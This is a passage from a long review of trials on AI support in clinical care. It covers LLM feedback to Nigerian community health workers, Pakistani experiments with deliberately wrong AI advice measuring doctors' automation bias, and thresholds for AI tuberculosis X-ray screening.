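The study covered 660 visits from January to May 2025. For the first few weeks, a software error made physicians always read the original plan first. They tended to judge whichever plan they read first more harshly, so the error would have made the AI look better than it was. Abaluck and colleagues discarded the physicians' ratings from those weeks, which left 491 visits with correct blinding. Most of the rating results cover 450 of these.

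The patients were also more complicated than those a community health extension worker is meant to treat. The health workers said they would normally have referred 77% of them to a physician.

### Many revisions, little improvement

After reading the feedback, health workers changed the diagnosis in 41% of notes, the test orders in 33% and the prescriptions in 54%. They reported that the feedback had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits and that it contained an error in 0.5%. They had to describe each error in writing, which may have discouraged them from reporting errors. On leaving the study, 10 of the 18 who answered the question agreed that the LLM had made errors.

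Frequent revisions do not prove that the AI changed many decisions. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025) points out that busy clinicians often write down only the next steps. When they see a more complete plan, they may add things they already intended to do.

The on-site physicians judged that 64% of the original plans contained at least one error, counting minor ones, and that 52% would cause the patient short-term harm. The share with an error was only 0.9 percentage points lower among the revised plans. The margin of error runs from about 4 points lower to 2 points higher, which rules out a large improvement by this measure.

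Some smaller changes were statistically significant. Revised plans were less likely to omit a needed medicine (down 2.5 percentage points from 38%) or care instructions (down 2.2 points from 41%). But they included more tests that the physicians considered useless, 10.2 per 100 patients instead of 8.0. The share of plans missing a diagnosis stayed at 43%. In about half of the cases, the physicians expected equal harm from both plans, and in the rest they preferred the revised plan only slightly more often than the original.

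Abaluck and colleagues found weak evidence that the feedback prevented some of the most harmful errors. The share of plans with a very large expected loss of healthy life fell by about one percentage point, a result on the edge of statistical significance. If this effect is real, it could matter more than the average effect, because preventing one death outweighs the harm of many unnecessary tests.

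### What the academic physicians saw

Three academic physicians from Kano, each with four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine, reviewed the plans for 59 patients. Two of the three rated each case, without knowing which plan was the revised one. They could read the health worker's notes, the on-site physician's notes and the test results. The researchers chose cases in which the on-site physician had seen serious harm in the original plan or a large difference between the two plans, so these results do not represent all patients.

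For the same 59 patients, the two groups of doctors gave these ratings:

| | Academic physicians, original plan | Change in revised plan | On-site physicians, original plan | Change in revised plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 63.4% | −15.8 points | 93.2% | −3.6 points |
| Short-term harm | 50.0% | −12.5 points | 90.5% | −5.0 points |
| Risk of long-term harm | 20.1% | −8.4 points | 47.1% | −6.5 points |

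All three improvements are statistically significant in the academic physicians' ratings, but none are in the on-site physicians' ratings. However, the on-site physicians' figures are imprecise because they cover only 59 patients, and the two groups' estimates for long-term harm are close. The groups disagreed most clearly about which plan was less harmful. The academic physicians favoured the revised plan much more often than the original, while the on-site physicians slightly favoured the original.

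The two groups also disagreed about individual plans. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between raters, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The kappa between an academic physician and the on-site physician was at most 0.06 for short-term harm and about 0.3 for long-term harm.

Much of the difference seems to have come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The researchers had told the LLM to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless the patient had signs of severe heart disease. Even so, their published example of feedback to a health worker begins with advice to recheck a reading of 163/107 and treat it if it stays high. The academic physicians apparently credited the revised plans for advice that the researchers had tried to discourage.

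The academic physicians may have been right, since they had more training than the on-site physicians and untreated high blood pressure causes strokes and heart disease years later. But a physician who has talked to the patient may know that the patient came about something else, or is unlikely to keep taking tablets for years. Abaluck and colleagues consider both explanations possible. The study did not follow the patients long enough to show who was right.

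Reviews based on written notes do not always favour the AI-assisted plan. Abaluck and colleagues also had GPT-5, a newer LLM, rate harm in the larger group of patients, and its ratings showed no significant improvement either. The academic physicians' more favourable ratings may therefore be partly due to which cases were selected and how much weight the physicians gave to blood pressure.

### The laboratory results

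Laboratory tests offer a check that does not depend on any doctor's opinion of the plans. The table shows how many patients with and without each condition would have been tested for it. The researchers counted patients with no relevant symptoms as not having the condition unless a test the physician had ordered came back positive.

| | Original plan | Revised plan | On-site physician |
|---|---|---|---|
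| Malaria: cases tested, out of 15 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Malaria: tests of patients without it | 300 | 278 | 129 |
| Urinary tract infection: cases tested, out of 15 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Urinary tract infection: tests of patients without it | 25 | 38 | 11 |
| Anaemia: cases tested, out of 49 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Anaemia: tests of patients without it | 37 | 60 | 16 |

The LLM's feedback lowered the share of screened patients who would have been tested for malaria unnecessarily from 52% under the original plans to 48% under the revised ones, still more than twice the physicians' 22%. Tests counted as unnecessary if the patient turned out not to have malaria or had no fever. Only 2.6% of patients had malaria, which is uncommon in the dry season, when the study took place.

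A health worker misapplied the LLM's feedback for one patient with malaria. The LLM had advised making sure that the malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker removed the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug.

For the other two conditions, the feedback led to more tests, but these found few additional cases. The revised plans included 24 more anaemia tests with a known result, and only one was positive. Testing 24 of the screened adults at random would have found two or three cases on average. The numbers are too small to show that the LLM chose worse than chance, but there is no sign that it identified the right patients. The extra urine tests found one more infection, and at about 50 cents each, they might still be worthwhile if treating that infection is valuable enough.

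Across all three conditions, 79 patients had a positive result. The original plans would have tested 19 of them, and the revised plans 20. Treatment did not improve measurably either. The plans included the wrong treatment, or wrongly omitted treatment, in about 7% of patient-condition pairs both before and after the feedback.

### Did the health workers filter the advice?

Abaluck and colleagues tested whether the health workers accepted good advice and rejected bad advice. They used GPT-5 to identify each change the LLM had recommended, then to judge whether it would bring the health worker's plan closer to the physician's and whether the health worker had made the change.

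The LLM recommended an average of 3.75 changes per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and 12% had no clear effect. Health workers followed 34% of the recommendations. Of those they followed, 58% brought the plan closer to the physician's, only slightly more than the 53% expected if they had chosen at random.

The published averages also allow a comparison by type of recommendation:

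| Type of recommendation | Closer to physician: number per patient | Closer: share followed | Further away: number per patient | Further away: share followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 0.49 | 52% | 0.43 | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 0.37 | 48% | 0.49 | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 0.36 | 34% | 0.16 | 11% |
| History and examination | 0.73 | 24% | 0.22 | 23% |
| All types | 1.98 | 37% | 1.32 | 34% |

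Abaluck and colleagues conclude that health workers did not filter out the less helpful advice. This is close to true for laboratory tests but too strong for prescriptions and advice to patients, where health workers were much more likely to follow a recommendation if the physician would have agreed with it. The overall difference is small partly because many helpful recommendations concerned the history and examination, and health workers rarely acted on those. They may also have asked some suggested questions without recording the answers, and GPT-5 could count only what they wrote down.

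Health workers rejected 66% of the recommendations that would have moved their plans away from the physician's, and 63% of those that would have moved their plans closer. Most of their apparent success therefore came from ignoring advice in general, although the 66% alone looks fairly good by the formula for harm that passes a check.

The same figures help explain why so many revisions had so little effect. Per patient, health workers made 0.74 changes that brought the plan closer to the physician's and 0.44 that moved it further away, for a net gain of 0.30. Following every recommendation would have produced a net gain of 0.66, and following only those that brought the plan closer to the physician's would have produced 1.98. By this measure, the advice would have been more useful if health workers had accepted all of it. But the measure is crude, because it gives a reminder to drink water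 the same weight as a dangerous drug.

The exact numbers depend on how the software sorts the recommendations. In a September 2025 talk with the same title as the trial's registration, Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) presented a preliminary analysis that found 2.8 recommended changes per patient and an average of 3.7 differences between the health worker's original plan and the physician's. The LLM had made a relevant suggestion for fewer than 10% of those differences, and health workers had followed such a suggestion for about 3%. Filtering the LLM's suggestions perfectly would therefore have left most of the differences in place.

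### Giving the model the physician's notes

The LLM might have given poor advice because the health workers' notes left out important symptoms. To test this, Abaluck and colleagues combined the symptoms and examination findings from the physician's note with the diagnosis and plan from the health worker's note. They sent the combined note to the LLM with the original instructions and compared the new recommendations with the old ones.

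Advice on laboratory tests improved. Recommendations that matched the physician's decisions rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and those that conflicted with them fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Advice on prescriptions barely changed. Across all types of advice, the LLM still made about 1.25 recommendations per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's, compared with 1.32 before.

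Missing information in the health workers' notes therefore explains only a small part of the problem. The physicians' notes may have been incomplete too, since physicians learn things they do not write down. The LLM may also have drawn different conclusions from the same facts. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

### What a reader of notes cannot see

A reviewer reading a note can spot a wrong dose, a drug that does not suit the recorded diagnosis, or a high blood pressure reading that nobody acted on, but cannot spot a symptom the health worker never asked about.

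In Kano, a health worker and a physician who saw the same patient on the same day often reached different diagnoses, so some symptoms may well have been missed. Even after the researchers grouped similar diagnoses, 73% of the health workers' original notes lacked a diagnosis that the physician had recorded, and 65% contained one that the physician had not. The academic physicians could compare the two accounts, but an expert who reviews cases remotely for a rural clinic would usually have only the health worker's.

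Notes also leave out much of what clinicians do. The systematic review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* includes a comparison of medical records with audio recordings of the same consultations. The records contained 83% of the blood pressure measurements but only 31% of the advice on giving up smoking. In poorer countries, primary care records are often missing or too low in quality to show what happened, according to *Comparing the use of direct observation, standardized patients and exit interviews*.

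Poor records can make care look better or worse than it was. *Quality of care in integrated community case management services in Bugoye, Uganda* assessed village health workers from their records. The researchers could not tell whether a worker had done a malaria test or counted a child's breaths correctly, so they may have overestimated the quality of care. But some workers had limited literacy, so their records may have made correct treatment look like a mistake.

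Written review is more suitable when the text is the care the patient receives, such as an answer to a question, than when it is a treatment plan, which depends much more on facts outside the text. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a Nigerian study, reviewers preferred health workers' answers to patients' questions when the workers had used ChatGPT. The reviewers could read the whole answer, but they could not see whether a patient would understand it or act on it.

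If health workers consistently fail to ask about a symptom, experts reviewing a clinic's AI tool will not discover it by reading more notes. Someone has to question, examine or test at least some of the patients again. In Kano, this meant a second full consultation for every patient. Few clinics could do that routinely, but a visiting physician could do it for a small random sample.

### Imperfect physicians, light support and an old model

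The on-site physicians were an imperfect standard. They would have tested only 16 of the 79 patients who had a positive result for one of the three conditions, fewer than the health workers would have tested even without the LLM. They might also have marked a revised plan as wrong when it was better than their own. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2025) recognised in their preregistered analysis plan that the physicians had the best information about the patients but could make mistakes. The academic physicians later reported serious errors by the on-site physicians in only two cases, though they too relied on what those physicians had written. The on-site physicians' mistakes could have hidden some benefit from the LLM, but they cannot explain why the laboratory results showed almost no gain in detection.

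The health workers also received only one round of feedback. They could not ask the LLM questions and had none of the coaching that Penda gave its clinicians in Kenya. Sautmann and colleagues chose this design because a tool that works without much support would be easier to introduce in many countries and would resemble the way health workers already use LLMs on their own. Their results therefore provide little evidence about what a more intensive programme could achieve. PATH's *CHEWA* project, for example, is designed to evaluate a voice assistant for the same type of Nigerian health worker. A tool that prompted for missing symptoms during the consultation might help more than one that comments on a finished note.

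The health workers also knew that nobody would carry out their plans, and they might have considered the feedback more carefully if they had been responsible for the treatment. But they faced no pressure from patients to prescribe unnecessary drugs, so their original plans may have been better than usual. Sautmann and colleagues add that these health workers had better training than average, which may have left less room for improvement.

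A more serious limitation is that the study used o1-mini, which is far weaker than current LLMs. More than a third of its recommendations would have moved plans away from the physician's. Fuller notes did little to fix this, so the model itself may have been a large part of the problem, and a newer one might do much better with the same notes. But its recommendations would still depend on health workers, who followed only 37% of the helpful ones in this study.

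In the World Bank's version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that LLM support for frontline health workers is "not yet a public health priority" in low- and middle-income countries. Their evidence is a good reason not to spend scarce health funds on one-off feedback from a model like o1-mini, but it is much weaker evidence against newer models or tools that come with training and supervision. Those would need their own trials with physicians who examine the patients.

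## Doctors given wrong AI advice in Pakistan

The health workers in Kano followed unhelpful advice almost as often as helpful advice, but the researchers there could judge the advice only against another clinician's opinion. Three randomised trials in Pakistan instead used written cases with agreed answers, and in two of them the researchers deliberately added errors to the AI advice. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), ran the trials with colleagues. The participants were qualified doctors who had all taken a course on what LLMs can and cannot do, how to write prompts and how to judge the answers. The course lasted 20 hours in the first two trials.

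### What trained doctors gained from an LLM

The first trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, ran from December 2024 to May 2025 with 60 doctors. All of them could use conventional resources, and half, chosen at random, could also use GPT-4o. Each doctor had 75 minutes for up to six cases. Experts graded the possible diagnoses each doctor listed, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

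Among the 58 doctors who finished, those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those without it. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

This gain is far larger than the two-point gain in the GPT-4 trial that Sánchez reviewed, where doctors without the LLM already scored 74%. The doctors in Pakistan had more room to improve, and their training may have helped them use the model. But both groups had taken the course, so the 27.5 points measure the effect of giving trained doctors an LLM, not the effect of training them. Qazi's talk abstract, *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, credits the gain to the training, but the study's design cannot show this.

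GPT-4o working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. But according to LUMS, doctors outperformed the model in 31% of cases, and Qazi said these involved warning signs and context that the model seemed to have missed. A doctor who always deferred to GPT-4o would have scored higher on average but done worse in those cases, which are hard to identify.

### Planting the errors

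The second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors between June and August 2025. Each doctor again had 75 minutes for six cases and could consult or ignore GPT-4o's recommendations. Twenty-two doctors received unaltered recommendations, and the other 22 received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, republished on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the errors were meant to be "subtle yet clinically significant" and identifiable by a trained doctor.

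*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the cases. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that disrupts signals between nerves and muscles. The altered recommendation gave the diagnosis as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which is usually fatal. It cited an electromyogram, a test of the muscles' electrical activity, that the doctors had never been given. A doctor could have caught the error from the antibodies or by looking for the missing test.

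Under the scoring plan in the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points for each plausible diagnosis, for the evidence they cited, for their final diagnosis and for up to three next steps. A doctor could thus lose points for poor reasoning and still name the right disease. The researchers also scored the final diagnosis separately:

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
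|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Final diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the planted errors affected only the other three, reasoning scores on those cases dropped by about 28 points, twice the average drop. Scores also varied more in the group with planted errors, as one would expect if those doctors did well on some cases and badly on others. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. The rest could not have been misled by its advice, so the effect on those who read it was probably even larger.

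### What the 14 points measure

Qazi's talk abstract wrongly describes the 14-point drop as "relative to unassisted physicians". The comparison group also had AI advice, but without the planted errors, and no group in the trial worked unassisted.

The mistake matters because a doctor who gets wrong advice also misses out on right advice. Suppose a doctor would score 60% on a case alone, 85% with right advice and 57% with wrong advice. The gap between right and wrong advice is 28 points, but the wrong advice lowered the doctor's score by only 3 points compared with having no AI. If the same doctor would have scored 80% alone, the wrong advice lowered the score by 23 points. The trial's results are consistent with both possibilities. The unassisted score of 42.6% from the first trial can't show which is correct, because nobody randomised doctors between the two trials.

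Other experiments did record doctors' judgments without AI, and they show that wrong advice can make those judgments less accurate. Bihorac cites a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 US clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Systematically biased AI predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points compared with their accuracy without AI. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had used recovered little of the loss.

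In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries answered questions before and after seeing an LLM's answer. Doctors abandoned their own answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where they were right at first and the LLM was wrong. But across all 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up only 23 right ones.

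### Following bad advice and missing what the AI leaves out

A doctor who accepted the AI's suggestion of ALS despite the antibodies made an error of commission. A doctor makes an error of omission by overlooking something because the AI did not mention it. One wrong recommendation can cause both, since a doctor busy considering ALS may never think of myasthenia gravis.

Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of omissions among ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI's prompts. The study was small, and its cases contained far more AI errors than a real screening programme would. LLMs can cause the same problem. In a study reported by Medical Economics, an AI drafted replies to patients' messages. One message described a child with textbook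 signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, but the draft gave generic information about stomach viruses. Only 5 of the 20 doctors flagged the omission.

One possible remedy is for doctors to write down their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, so that they have something to compare it with, but the evidence so far is not encouraging. In one trial that Bihorac cites, 70 US doctors scored 82% when they gave their opinion first and 85% when the AI did, but the difference was not statistically significant. In another experiment, 48 doctors listened to heart sounds while an AI became steadily less reliable, and recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy.

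### Why training did not remove the bias

All 44 doctors in the second trial had taken the course, so, as Sánchez points out, the trial cannot show how much the training helped, if at all. It does show that wrong advice can still do considerable harm after doctors have had 20 hours of training, including practice in evaluating AI answers.

A course can teach doctors that LLMs make mistakes, but they need medical knowledge to tell which of six recommendations is wrong. Sánchez suggests that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, though no trial has tested this directly.

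Deferring to the model was also sensible most of the time. In the first trial, GPT-4o alone scored roughly 40 points higher than doctors working without it. A doctor who knows this and has about 12 minutes for a case has good reason to accept a plausible answer. A course that only made doctors more suspicious would lead them to reject more good advice too.

Experience seems to reduce the harm from wrong AI advice but not eliminate it. In an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists both rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly and the very experienced ones 45.5%.

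Some of the bias may have little to do with AI. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which researchers attributed the same wrong advice either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice lowered doctors' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. If doctors defer to confident advice from any source, teaching them about the weaknesses of LLMs addresses only part of the problem.

### A traffic light for AI advice

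Qazi, Ali and colleagues next tried warning doctors about individual recommendations in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. Seventy-two doctors trained in AI worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases, this time for both groups. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on medical benchmarks and, beside each recommendation, a numerical rating and a traffic light.

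According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average rating determined the colour. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's general accuracy, orange meant it was above that accuracy but below 100%, and green meant all three models were fully confident. GPT-5.1 had also given the recommendation, so only the other two models were independent of ChatGPT.

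GPT-5.1's rating can change the colour of the light. Suppose ChatGPT's general accuracy is 85%, the two outside models rate a recommendation 78% and 80%, and GPT-5.1 rates it 100%. The average is 86%, so the light is orange, but without GPT-5.1 the average would be 79% and the light would be red.

Doctors who received the warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The third trial used a newer model and had no group with unaltered advice, so it cannot show how much of the second trial's 14-point loss the warnings reversed. Some of the gain could also have come from the three sound recommendations, if a favourable rating persuaded doctors to follow them.

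The trial also cannot separate the effects of the warning's two parts, because every doctor in the treatment group saw both. That would take four groups, with one seeing only the general accuracy figure, one only the traffic light, one both and one neither. The traffic light seems more likely to account for most of the effect, since the general figure was the same for every case and did not show which advice was wrong. The figure could still have made doctors more careful throughout.

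It is unclear whether the doctors or the light caught the errors. The doctors made the final decisions, but the light was itself an AI check of the AI's recommendations. If the light was accurate, a doctor could avoid errors by rejecting every red recommendation without reading it. One way to measure how much the doctors added would be to include a group for whom the software withheld any recommendation rated red.

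The light may also work less well on real mistakes. Researchers planted the errors in the advice, so GPT-5.1 was rating claims it might never have made. It would probably be more confident in its own mistakes, and the other two models might make the same ones if they were trained on similar texts.

A green light on a wrong diagnosis could do harm by leading doctors to abandon a correct answer. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, an LLM displayed sources for its answers, and doctors rated whether each source supported the answer. When the LLM was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions if they saw no supporting source, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one source supported the LLM. Some doctors may have found support in the sources because the wrong answer already appealed to them.

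### From written cases to a crowded clinic

Half of the recommendations in the planted-error groups were wrong. Real tools err less often. Reviewers of AI Consult, for example, found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of its answers. If wrong advice lowers a doctor's score by 28 points compared with right advice, an error rate of 7.8% would lower the average score by about 2 points. That is much less than the 27.5 points doctors gained from GPT-4o in the first trial, but wrong advice could still harm individual patients.

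Doctors may also become less vigilant over time if an AI seldom errs, according to a brief from AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research and quality. A 75-minute experiment is too short for that habit to develop, but it could develop in a doctor who reads hundreds of sound recommendations over several months.

Written cases also make checking easier because the relevant findings are already on the page. In a clinic, someone has to ask whether the weakness gets worse during the day and order the antibody test. Doctors in the trials had about as long per case as a Kenyan clinical officer has for a whole consultation, but they had no patient to question or examine and no other patients waiting. The second trial's registration lists time pressure, fatigue and incentives to work fast among the factors that could worsen automation bias, but the researchers did not vary any of them.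 However, a doctor in a clinic can wait for a test result before deciding.

Evidence from real care is mixed. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs. In Kenya, clinicians at least partly adopted 58% of the harmful advice in the safety review. But *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, found no detectable difference between notes written by doctors with and without the chatbot's help. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it is little evidence of how those doctors would respond to a wrong recommendation,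 because the comparison covered all the notes together.

The Pakistani trials also tested only doctors, whereas many AI tools in poorer countries are for people with less training. If the pattern among Dratsch's radiologists holds for them, clinical officers and community health workers would be easier to mislead than the doctors in Lahore. They might also gain more from good advice, so a trial of warnings for these workers would need to measure the effects of both good and wrong advice, and include a group without AI.

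## Tuberculosis screening without a human X-ray reader

In the Kenyan, Nigerian and Pakistani studies, a health worker or doctor could read each piece of AI advice and decide what to do with it. In tuberculosis screening, a software score can determine who gets a further test without anyone looking at the X-ray. Programmes use this software because radiologists are scarce and asking about symptoms misses many cases. Over 80% of people with tuberculosis do not report a cough lasting more than two weeks, according to *Bridging the analog divide* (Codlin, Dao and colleagues, 2026).

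A screening team typically sets up a tent or parks a truck in a crowded district. A radiographer takes a digital chest X-ray, sometimes with a machine small enough to carry. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software scores the image for signs of tuberculosis, from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100 depending on the product. The team asks anyone who scores at or above a set threshold to cough up sputum, which a laboratory tests for the bacterium's DNA, usually with Xpert. People who test positive start treatment. People who score below the threshold usually go home unless they have symptoms that call for a sputum test.

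The score is not a probability. In a Ugandan programme that used a scale from 0 to 1, only 2.9% of people who scored between 0.5 and 0.59 and had a sputum test tested positive.

People still make two important decisions in this pathway. Someone chooses the threshold before screening starts, and clinicians and laboratory staff confirm afterwards who has the disease. The sputum test catches most of the software's false alarms, though each one uses up a test. It can't detect tuberculosis in people who score below the threshold, because they never get the test. Choosing the threshold therefore replaces much of the judgement a human reader would make about each X-ray, and that one choice applies to thousands of people.

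### WHO's policy

Since 2021, WHO has recommended that CAD "may be used in place of human readers" to screen people aged 15 and over, and to sort patients who arrive with symptoms. It kept this recommendation in its newer guidelines (WHO, 2025). The recommendation is conditional, meaning its value depends on local circumstances, and WHO rated the evidence behind it as low-certainty (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond overall accuracy*). WHO does not recommend CAD for children under 15.

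WHO based the policy on studies in which CAD performed about as well as human readers. Codlin and colleagues' comparison in Viet Nam is a recent example. Ten clinicians who treat tuberculosis read 1,466 X-rays, 58 of them from people with the disease. Their average sensitivity was 79.0% and their average specificity was 84.8%. With its threshold set to give the same sensitivity, a CAD product called Genki had a specificity of 95.2%. For every 1,000 people without tuberculosis, the clinicians' readings would have led to 152 unnecessary sputum tests, compared with 48 for the software's.

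The comparison probably overstates the software's accuracy somewhat. Codlin and colleagues chose Genki's threshold on the same images they used to test it. Nobody had tested the sputum of people whose X-rays looked normal to both the original radiologist and another CAD product, so any cases that both missed were counted as healthy.

More than 20 CAD products are on the market, according to *Scanned* (Min, Halton and colleagues, 2025), a commentary from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). To help countries choose, WHO invited manufacturers in 2024 to submit their software for independent evaluation. WHO approved six products in its 2025 policy statement, according to *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (EATG, 2025), a WHO notice republished by a European HIV patients' organisation. The six are CAD4TB, INSIGHT CXR, qXR, DrAid, Genki and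 InferRead DR Chest. According to the notice, people who screen positive should have a confirmatory test before starting treatment.

WHO is also adding CAD to its prequalification programme, which checks the quality and safety of health products. United Nations agencies, donors and national authorities use the programme's list of prequalified products when buying, according to Europa Press' *La OMS amplía su programa de precalificación de dispositivos médicos con anticonceptivos* (2026). WHO's *Prequalification of Medical Devices* describes the CAD assessments, which began in 2026, as a pilot. A product must first pass WHO's policy assessment.

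The draft specification from WHO (2024) covers only software that replaces the human reader. Manufacturers cannot use it for software that assists a trained reader, such as a product that leaves a radiologist in charge of every image. Under the draft, manufacturers should compare their product with at least three radiologists and check both against laboratory results. For a study of ordinary screening in which 2% of people have tuberculosis, it recommends more than 15,350 participants. The evidence should cover different ages, both sexes, people with HIV and people who have had tuberculosis before.

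The draft still relies on trained radiographers to take the X-rays and recognise a poor image or a foreign object. This matters because, in MSF's experience, CAD often cannot detect that an image is too poor to score reliably.

Manufacturers must also explain their recommended threshold and say whether it should differ between groups. But neither the policy statement nor the draft sets one threshold for everyone, so programmes have to choose their own.

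### What a lower threshold buys in Uganda

The best evidence on this choice comes from a screening programme around Kampala. In *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) analysed X-rays of 52,835 people aged 15 and over, with or without symptoms. The team recruited participants near health centres and in busy places such as markets, and scored the X-rays with qXR.

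Most earlier studies tested the sputum of few people with low scores, which made it hard to know how many cases the software missed. The Ugandan team began with the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5 but lowered it to 0.2 after a month and to 0.1 four months later. It could then see how many people between 0.1 and 0.5 had tuberculosis. Sung and colleagues estimated accuracy from the 45,758 people screened after the last change:

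| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79.1% | 94.8% |
| 0.1 | 89.9% | 83.6% |

These sensitivities depend on an assumption about people who scored below 0.1, because Sung and colleagues did not ask them for sputum. They assumed that 0.1% of this group would have tested positive, based on another Ugandan study that had offered everyone a sputum test. If the true share were 0.3%, sensitivity would fall to 65.6% at a threshold of 0.5 and 74.5% at 0.1. The effect is this large because 83% of everyone screened scored below 0.1. The 0.3% figure is probably too pessimistic, since it is the estimated rate for Uganda as a whole and people with clear X-rays should have a lower one. Specificity barely changes, because nearly all of these people do not have tuberculosis under either assumption.

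The study's results can be scaled to a programme that screens 10,000 people, assuming that everyone who is asked can produce sputum:

| Score | People | Share testing positive | Cases | Tests per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 540 | 12.4% | 67 | 8 |
| 0.1 to 0.49 | 1,150 | 1.2% | 14 | 83 |
| Below 0.1 | 8,310 | 0.1% (assumed) | 8 | not tested |

At a threshold of 0.5, the programme does 540 sputum tests and finds 67 cases. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 roughly triples the number of tests, to 1,690, and finds about a fifth more cases, for a total of 81. The example implies sensitivities of 75% and 91%, which differ slightly from the published ones because it uses test results from the whole study.

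A threshold of 0.2 would be a compromise. Nearly half of the extra tests went to people with scores between 0.1 and 0.19, but those people accounted for less than a third of the extra cases. Finding one case among them took 127 tests.

Laboratories may be able to reduce the cost of a low threshold by pooling samples. WHO's updated diagnostic guidelines include testing several people's sputum together where resources are very tight. If a laboratory pooled samples from the 1,150 people in groups of four and retested each person in a positive group, it would need about 340 tests instead of 1,150. This estimate ignores any cases missed because pooling dilutes the samples. The guidelines also add tongue swabs for people who cannot produce sputum. In Uganda, about one in ten of those asked could not.

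Having a radiologist read the 8,310 lowest-scoring X-rays would be an inefficient way to find the remaining 8 cases, and some of those cases would probably look normal to the radiologist too. Chen and colleagues cite a survey in rural South Africa in which expert radiologists judged the X-rays of 19 of 99 people with confirmed tuberculosis to be normal.

### Thresholds by age and sex

The same score can mean different risks for different people. In Uganda, the screening found tuberculosis in 1.2% of men and 0.3% of women. Older people were no more likely than younger ones to have tuberculosis, but they were almost three times as likely to score at least 0.1, probably because more of them had other lung conditions or scars from old infections. A single threshold therefore sends many older women for tests that are very unlikely to find tuberculosis.

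Sung and colleagues estimated the score at which 2% of each group would test positive, so that finding one case would take about 50 tests of people with that score:

| | Aged 15–39 | Aged 40 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Women | 0.52 | 0.89 |

These four thresholds had a sensitivity of 76.9%, compared with 75.0% for a single threshold of 0.65 that wrongly flagged the same share of healthy people. The four thresholds would find about two more of every 100 cases without extra testing. This gain was barely statistically significant, and a similar gain from a lower set of thresholds was not significant. The researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same people, so the benefit could be smaller elsewhere.

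The rule would also need explaining, because a woman of 50 with a score of 0.8 would go home without a test while a man of 30 with a score of 0.5 would get one. This makes sense if the aim is to find as many cases as possible with a fixed number of tests, but staff who see only her X-ray might find it hard to accept.

### The clinic where half the patients scored too low

Age and sex make a modest difference compared with advanced HIV disease, which weakens the immune system so badly that people are vulnerable to other infections. Tuberculosis is the leading cause of death among people with advanced HIV disease, but it often looks unusual on their X-rays or does not show up at all.

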